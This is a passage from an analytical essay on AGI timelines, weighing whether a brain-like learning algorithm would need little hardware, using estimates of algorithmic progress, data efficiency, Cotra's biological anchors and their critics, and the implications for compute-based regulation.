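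This is still an estimate of what the brain computes, divided by the factor he thinks a good programmer could save. The training figure also depends on his 100-fold saving, so any doubt about the saving applies to that figure too. He is also unsure how long the search will take, and usually says 5 to 25 years.

### Would someone have found it already?

Besides the wheeled suitcase and the Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes mentions the theory of cause and effect. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. He also lists nuclear chain reactions, with some hesitation. Nobody could have built a reactor much earlier, because the necessary physics was unknown, but AI could also be waiting on a missing piece of theory.

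These cases answer only the simplest form of the objection, that a valuable idea can't go unnoticed. A sudden jump is harder to explain. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone should have a worse version of it. People would combine that version with language models wherever it helped, and the result would look like existing progress continuing, perhaps faster. Evolution also built the brain in mostly useful steps, so an engineer who rediscovers some of them should get some of the benefit.

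One possible reply is that copying a finished machine differs from inventing it. Inventors arrived at the modern steam engine through many cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes adds that a new algorithm won't attract much attention or money until it does things that language models can't, and language models can do a great deal. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to an AI that is much better than people at nearly everything would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work.

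That would explain why nobody has seen the algorithm coming, but it makes his claim hard to test, since he predicts few signs before the breakthrough. The history of language models is evidence against so short a final stage. Their central ideas would fit in a guide of about 30 pages, yet turning them into the systems of 2026 took years of research and engineering.

### Do discoveries need large experiments?

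Having enough hardware to run a better algorithm doesn't make it easy to find if finding it requires huge experiments. Two of the best-known breakthroughs in recent AI research didn't require them. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular, on two gaming GPUs in less than a week. In 2017, the Google team that invented the transformer trained its largest model on eight GPUs in three and a half days. These examples support Byrnes's expectation that the next breakthrough will come from researchers who test small models and publish their code.

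But researchers needed far larger machines to show what either invention could do. The first version of a brain-like algorithm might be just as wasteful. If it needed a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, training would take 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, about the scale of Grok 4. Existing hardware would then be enough for a handful of companies, but a home computer would not be enough until researchers had made the algorithm a thousand times more efficient.

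### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. A rate of 3 times a year means developers can match last year's result with a third of the computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction, and estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months, a rate of 2.8 times a year. The uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to rates of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

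Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI has put the rate at about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated 16 to 60 times a year for what he calls catch-up progress, the rate at which the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. That rate may include help that the first model at that level didn't have, because developers can train a later model partly on text written by a stronger one.

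| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Time to a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 6.7 years |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 6 | 3.9 |
| Scher, low | 16 | 2.5 |
| Scher, high | 60 | 1.7 |

A 1,000-fold fall in training compute would bring GPT-4 down to the 2 × 10²² FLOP that Byrnes has in mind. Ordinary research could deliver that saving within a decade, but the result would be a GPT-4 trained with less compute, not an AGI. The rates measure how fast compute requirements fall for things developers already know how to build, so they don't show how much compute a skill that no model has would need.

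Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to apply these rates to small machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' work implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Innovations they didn't test might add another factor of 10 at most. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with computation.

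A made-up example shows how an advantage can grow this way. Suppose a model's avoidable error shrinks in proportion to C^−0.05 with an old design and C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is the training computation. Suppose also that the two designs are equally good at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a comparison at that scale would show no difference. The new design then needs a tenth as much computation to match an old model trained with 10²¹ FLOP, and a hundredth as much to match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

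If new designs usually behave like this, a small laboratory could discover the right algorithm and not realise it. The gains would also go mainly to the owners of large data centres. Byrnes rightly sees no reason why the next algorithm should follow the curve of either LSTMs or transformers, since those two curves differ. But the one big design change that researchers have measured closely helped large machines much more than small ones.

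None of these rates can predict when a new kind of algorithm will appear. They average many small improvements with one or two large ones, and a single switch, from LSTMs to transformers, is too little history to estimate how often such switches happen. They also measure computation rather than data. Part of the progress came from training smaller models on more text, which saves computation but widens the gap between how much data models and people use.

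### Paying for data with computation

Knoche's June 2026 essay argues against the inference that data-efficient algorithms would need only small hardware. He accepts that algorithms can still improve a great deal. But most of the methods he expects to close the data-efficiency gap, such as planning inside a learned simulator, replaying old experience and generating extra text, save data by doing more computation on each example. He concludes that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card could reasonably supply.

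Knoche allows for exceptions. Early training on patterned grids, for example, saved both data and computation. Such a method moves a system closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. He expects researchers to use up these easy gains and then need more computation to save more data.

Whether Byrnes is right depends on how far today's methods are from that frontier. A list of known methods can't settle this, because he is talking about an unknown one. The best evidence for his view is the brain. At Carlsmith's central estimate, thirty years of thinking takes a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and a person learns from a tiny fraction of the text. If that estimate is roughly right, the brain uses less of both, so a trade-off between data and computation can't fully explain why people need so little data.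 However, this comparison leaves out evolution's long search, and it involves learners with quite different skills. It would also fail if the brain's true speed were near the top of the published range.

Byrnes made a similar point in the comments on the essay. He wrote that he expected AGI to need little hardware mainly because of guesses about how much computation the brain does, not because of sample efficiency. Refuting the inference from data to hardware therefore weakens the five-step argument, which starts with the data gap, but does little to weaken his position. He agreed that it is coherent to see the brain as an enormous language model that learns from little data because it is so big, but he rejects that picture because of differences he sees between brains and language models, including that people don't learn by pure imitation.

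Knoche is much less sure about running an AGI than about training one. A finished model can be much smaller than the system that produced it, so he thinks an AGI might run on a gaming card that could never have trained it. It probably couldn't improve itself much on that card, though, because continued learning would need the same compute-heavy planning and replay. Another reader doubted that one card would be enough to train an AGI, but thought this would hardly affect when AGI arrives, because they expected data-centre hardware for quadrillion-parameter models to be widely available in three to five years.

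The data gap can also lead people to think AGI is further away. Knoche cites Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective Altruism Forum writer who argues that AGI isn't close because nobody knows how to make machines learn from as little data as people do. Byrnes saw no contradiction between this and his own view, since an algorithm can need little compute to run and still be decades away.

### A new paradigm on top of large models

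Many people who doubt that language models will become AGI conclude that it must be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for situations of great ignorance. As he explains it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In a common mathematical version, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of still waiting for the next one after t more years is

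T ÷ (T + t).

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of another advance of that size within nine years is 50 per cent. The chance within three years is 25 per cent, since 9 ÷ (9 + 3) leaves a 75 per cent chance of still waiting. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same formula gives a 50 per cent chance within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within a little over five. It also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning.

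The result depends on which past discovery one starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason step by step in 2024. The typical wait is about seventy years if one starts from the first and two years if one starts from the last. The rule is a good answer to anyone who is certain that a new paradigm is decades away, but it is too sensitive to the starting point to be much use as a forecast.

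Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale. Now that the data centres exist, any company willing to bet on a new method could give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. One recent method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, became a central part of training leading models during 2025 alone. On this view existing hardware may well be enough, but only in the sense of the large data centres built for language models, and he expects a new paradigm to carry on from wherever language models stop.

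Byrnes doubts that the two kinds of system will combine so smoothly. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she will probably ask what he means, whereas a language model trained on Bob's words learns to repeat them in similar situations. Byrnes thinks that building this habit of repetition into Alice would hinder her understanding. But engineers wouldn't have to copy human learning so closely. They could let a new system learn from vast amounts of human text in whatever way helped it. If this worked, the new system would gain language models' knowledge, but like them it would need vast amounts of data.

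Continual learning, which means learning from experience after training has finished, is most often named as the ability AI still lacks. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement about how hard it is to achieve. In June 2025 Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that researchers wouldn't solve within a few years, and Sutskever later agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

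Continual learning would be little use without better sample efficiency. A new employee might need to see a task five or ten times. An AI system that needed a hundred times as many demonstrations would need 500 to 1,000, more than most managers would have the patience to give. Notes and long prompts avoid this problem only for short tasks.

### Companies looking for data-efficient learning

The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index to build systems that learn more like people. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data efficient than current models, which is close to the ratios of a large model's training text to the words a person encounters. It is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small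 steps to reduce error. The company is focusing on research for now and mentions robotics, retail and science as later uses.

Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation and has been seeking $500 million to $1 billion. He wants to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. Even with that improvement, a model that now needs 15 trillion tokens would need 150 billion, or 750 times as many as Patel estimates for a person.

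Tworek's account of leaving OpenAI helps Byrnes answer the objection that someone would have found the algorithm by now. According to The Decoder, Tworek left because fundamental research of this kind was no longer a priority there. If other large companies made the same choice, the billions they spent on AI paid for much less research into new learning algorithms than the total suggests.

Both companies describe their goals in terms of data, so success wouldn't by itself show that AGI needs little hardware. To test that, they would also have to report how much computation they used, including any for generating extra text or training a helper model. Their budgets don't suggest that they expect to work on gaming computers either. $180 million would buy about 6,000 H100s at roughly $30,000 each.

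## How forecasts of AGI use brain and genome figures

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report that used figures for the brain, the genome and evolution to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then worked out when a developer could afford it.

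### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra called her estimates of training computation anchors, and Epoch AI published a summary of them in 2022. The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as one upbringing, which she counted from birth to age 32:

training FLOP = brain's FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds

Epoch AI puts the result at about 10²⁷ FLOP and Cotra's adjusted median at 10²⁸. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, 32 years comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, so her median allows for a machine that learns ten thousand times less efficiently than a brain. She still gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. One reason is that machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that, if so little computation were enough, a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, would already have had a substantial chance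 of being transformative.

The genome anchor assumes that developers have to find something like the genome. Their model runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 775 million. Each trial of the model lasts years, because it takes that long to see whether a change to the parameters helped:

training FLOP = brain's FLOP/s × seconds per trial × number of trials

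According to scaling laws for neural networks, the number of trials needed to train a model depends on how many parameters it has. Cotra's genome anchor has a median of 10³³ FLOP for training and a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast. If each trial runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about three years, that is enough for 10 billion trials, or 13 for each byte of the genome.

In the five-step argument, the small genome is a reason to expect that AGI needs little hardware. In Cotra's calculation, it leads to a compute estimate 100,000 times higher than the lifetime anchor, because she includes the compute needed to search for the right bytes. Finding a short learning procedure can take a great deal of compute even if running it takes little.

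The evolution anchor counts the computation of all ancestral brains:

training FLOP = animals alive at once × FLOP/s per animal × seconds since the first neurons

Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals with the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm, and arrived at 10⁴¹ FLOP. If neurons evolved about 600 million years ago, that is some 5,000 operations a second per animal, or a little under one for each synapse of the nematode *C. elegans*. This anchor also has a weight of 10 per cent. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP instead. Critics add that the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in, so it isn't a safe upper limit.

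Cotra gave most of the weight to three further anchors. These assume a neural network that runs at the brain's speed and needs as much data as scaling laws suggest for its size. They differ in the "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped.

| Anchor | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
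| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are much too low | | 10% |

Much of the difference between the lifetime and neural network anchors comes from sample efficiency. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10³² FLOP is about three billion years of experience, while the lifetime anchor allows for 32 years. A forecaster who expects machines to learn from as little data as people do should therefore put far more weight on the top row than Cotra did.

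Ajeya Cotra combined her biological anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which includes an imaginary conversation with Moravec. In a 1988 book, Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected AGI at around the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, but AGI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec had a graph only for how much computing power exists, while the date of AGI also depends on how much researchers know about building minds and how much computing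 power AGI takes at each level of knowledge.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with the game of Go, in a challenge quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He asks for a program that plays at professional level using the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program from a decade later. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years, so ten years of progress should reduce it by a factor of about 8 to 16. But in 2006 researchers were just starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers. Extra computation on that scale wouldn't have made up for the missing methods, and it might not make up for a missing method for learning from little data either.

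Yudkowsky is also confident that AGI could run on less computation than the brain uses. One of his reasons is that the brain uses about half a million times more energy to compute than physics requires, largely because neurons have to pump ions in and out before they can fire again. This waste is in the brain's hardware, so it is only weak evidence about how much computation the brain's algorithm wastes.

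Defenders of the report replied that it was never meant to pinpoint a date. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a huge model by brute force, and Epoch AI calls the resulting date a "soft upper bound" because a cleverer method would only bring it forward. Yudkowsky answered that if better methods are likely to come first, a forecast centred on 2050 is predictably too late. He treated this as separate from his main complaint, that the biological figures are very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

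### What the forecast got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra's forecast was roughly right about spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later put the rate at about 200 per cent. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress than that. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

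Alexander combines spending, chips and algorithms into "effective compute", which grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. This faster growth matters more to the forecast than the choice between neighbouring anchors. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, ten orders of magnitude less than the genome anchor. Closing that gap would take 18 years at the expected rate, until 2038, but just under ten years at the faster rate, until about 2030. Alexander cites a more careful recalculation by John Crox that also gives 2030.

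Alexander thinks that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050. Both judgements are provisional because, by Alexander's account, AGI has still not arrived, so he is comparing an old forecast with the forecasts of 2026. The correction brings the date forward by twenty years, although nobody has closed the data gap. Effective compute doesn't separately measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar job from little experience, so a model could reach the required total and still lack that ability.

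### Have training runs passed the lifetime anchor?

Grok 4's training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years, by Carlsmith's central estimate, but only a twentieth of Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor.

However, Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, training Grok 4, released in 2025, was equivalent to using about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or twelve times her median. By that measure, developers have passed the lifetime anchor, so if the resulting models aren't transformative, producing one through ordinary training requires more compute than the anchor estimates.

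That conclusion doesn't apply to an algorithm that learns as the brain does. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that Cotra gave the anchor too little weight. One of her reasons was that it didn't fit the size and training needs of existing neural networks, but Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm. He thinks the large training runs show that companies already have the hardware for AGI but don't yet know the method.

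Experiments on this scale are also getting cheaper. A reader of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more groups could then test new learning algorithms with that much compute. The reader thought this was a reason to take the possibility of AGI within ten years seriously, but not enough by itself to put the chance above about 25 per cent.

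### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Byrnes expects a long wait followed by a very short transition. He thinks that once someone finds the new kind of algorithm, going from a research curiosity to an AI that far surpasses people will take at most two years, and possibly no time at all. He reasons that a system that learns any job as a person does would not need a separate engineering project for each one. *AI 2027*, which forecasts that language models will reach that level, estimates that similar progress will take millions of person-years of work.

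Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same inefficiency and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. The main example is AlphaStar, which learned from 971,000 human games and then, by Bouchard's figure, played against itself for 60,000 years. A professional who spent every waking hour from birth to age 35 on StarCraft II would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. With Knoche's estimate of 13,300 years of self-play, the ratio is about 580.

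Bouchard argues that more data can't make up for such a gap because in many jobs the data doesn't exist. Psychotherapy sessions, for example, are almost never recorded because they are private. Jobs also change, as StarCraft does when opponents invent new tactics. Bouchard thinks AlphaStar would be favored against a professional in a five-game match, but that the human would win a hundred-game series over a month by learning its weaknesses.

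These are good reasons to doubt that a fixed set of skills amounts to AGI, but they don't support such a low probability. AlphaStar had no general pretraining, whereas GPT-6 Astra has since worked out unfamiliar puzzle games in about as few moves as people do. Bouchard also says elsewhere that nobody can predict when researchers will solve the underlying problems, which is hard to reconcile with near certainty that they won't by 2032.

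Knoche, who takes neither side, thinks researchers already know roughly which ingredients are missing and that the remaining work is mostly to combine them and scale them up. He expects uneven progress because this takes a lot of computation. Superhuman AI programmers, for example, may arrive well before agents that remember what happened last month. One of his readers expects language models to become a "hobbled" AGI that is slow to learn deep skills and therefore doesn't improve itself quickly.

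All three writers agree that current systems lack something, but they disagree about how hard it is to find and how much computation it will need. A ratio between two amounts of data is not enough to determine either.

### Automation without human data efficiency

A model that learns inefficiently can still be very profitable. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, because a human career is too short and that person could work on only one project at a time. But a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions.

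If collecting the examples and marking schemes for one skill costs $30 million, that is $30 per worker when a million people do the work, but $600,000 per worker when only 50 do. A company would probably do better to keep employing the 50. Knoche similarly thinks machines could remain 100 times less data efficient than people and still automate many jobs quickly. In his view, people would be left with work that changes faster than a company can retrain a model, or that costs more to automate than it pays in wages.

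Patel thinks the approach fails in jobs that regularly present problems unlike anything in the training data. He includes software engineering, although many people expect AI to take over that job first. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. Higher demand wouldn't clearly support his point about unfamiliar problems, because AI could also raise demand by making software cheaper, so that customers order more of it.

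### Asking AI to solve the problem

According to Patel, the AI companies plan to deal with these harder jobs by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether this can work. The plan is difficult because the automated researchers would themselves learn inefficiently, and Bouchard considers research one of the least predictable jobs.

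Research on learning algorithms has an advantage over most other research, however, because a computer can run the experiment and score the result. A contest such as NanoGPT Slowrun measures progress with one number. An automated researcher can test thousands of ideas this way, so it doesn't have to learn from each failure as efficiently as a person would. The BabyLM entry that Qiushi Engine reportedly developed on its own is a small example.

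This kind of search works best when small improvements show up in small experiments. Byrnes suggests that the right algorithm may look unimpressive until all its parts are in place. If so, a program that keeps only what raises the score could discard it early. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers, as programming tools and search engines do, but not to replace them.

### How an overhang would affect the speed of change

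With a hardware overhang, developers could soon run many copies of the first working AGI. Otherwise, the number of AGIs could grow only as fast as companies build chips, data centres and power stations. Byrnes thinks the world may already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs by the time someone finds the algorithm.

The number of AGIs a company could run depends heavily on how much hardware each copy needs. A company with a million H100s could run a million AGIs if each needs one chip. If each needs 1,000 chips, the company could run only 1,000, or 128,000 if Carmack is right that 128 copies could share the same machines. A new algorithm might also run poorly on GPUs, in which case part of the apparent overhang would disappear until someone designed better chips.

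Byrnes thinks developers could gain months at best by choosing to go slowly, and only with excellent secrecy and a large lead over their rivals. His view follows from his low hardware estimate. If training took a large data centre, fewer groups could race, and governments could more easily enforce an agreement between those groups.

### Rules that track large data centres

Some AI rules use training computation to decide which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes expects AGI to take 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1/500 of that threshold. He thinks it would help only slightly for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what they run, since tens of thousands of groups could train an AGI elsewhere. He also sees little hope of controlling the research,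 which consists of small experiments that people publish openly. He notes that when the United States restricted the export of an algorithm, it spread anyway, and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

Knoche claims that data efficiency requires more computation, and he draws the opposite conclusion from this. If training an AGI takes at least a thousand times the computation a gaming card can supply, governments can still monitor the places where it might happen. But those places might be smaller than the ones the rules were designed to cover. A thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, and the chips would cost about $30 million.

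Oversight of large data centres would still have some value even if Byrnes were right about training. A small group might train an AGI on ten chips, but it would need a large data centre to run a million copies. Governments that can monitor or restrict the biggest sites would therefore have some control over how quickly the technology spreads. If the first version of the algorithm were inefficient enough to need a large data centre for training, they could monitor that too.

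One reader of Byrnes's essay worries that limits on computation would bring AGI sooner, because companies that couldn't build larger models would look harder for efficient algorithms. The worry is reasonable. Companies that spend billions on chips already have a reason to look for them, but Tworek's account of leaving OpenAI suggests that building larger models can crowd out fundamental research.

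Fixed training-compute thresholds will become less effective even without a breakthrough. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train will take 2 × 10²² in less than six years. Regulators would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more and more harmless models, or judge models by what they can do.
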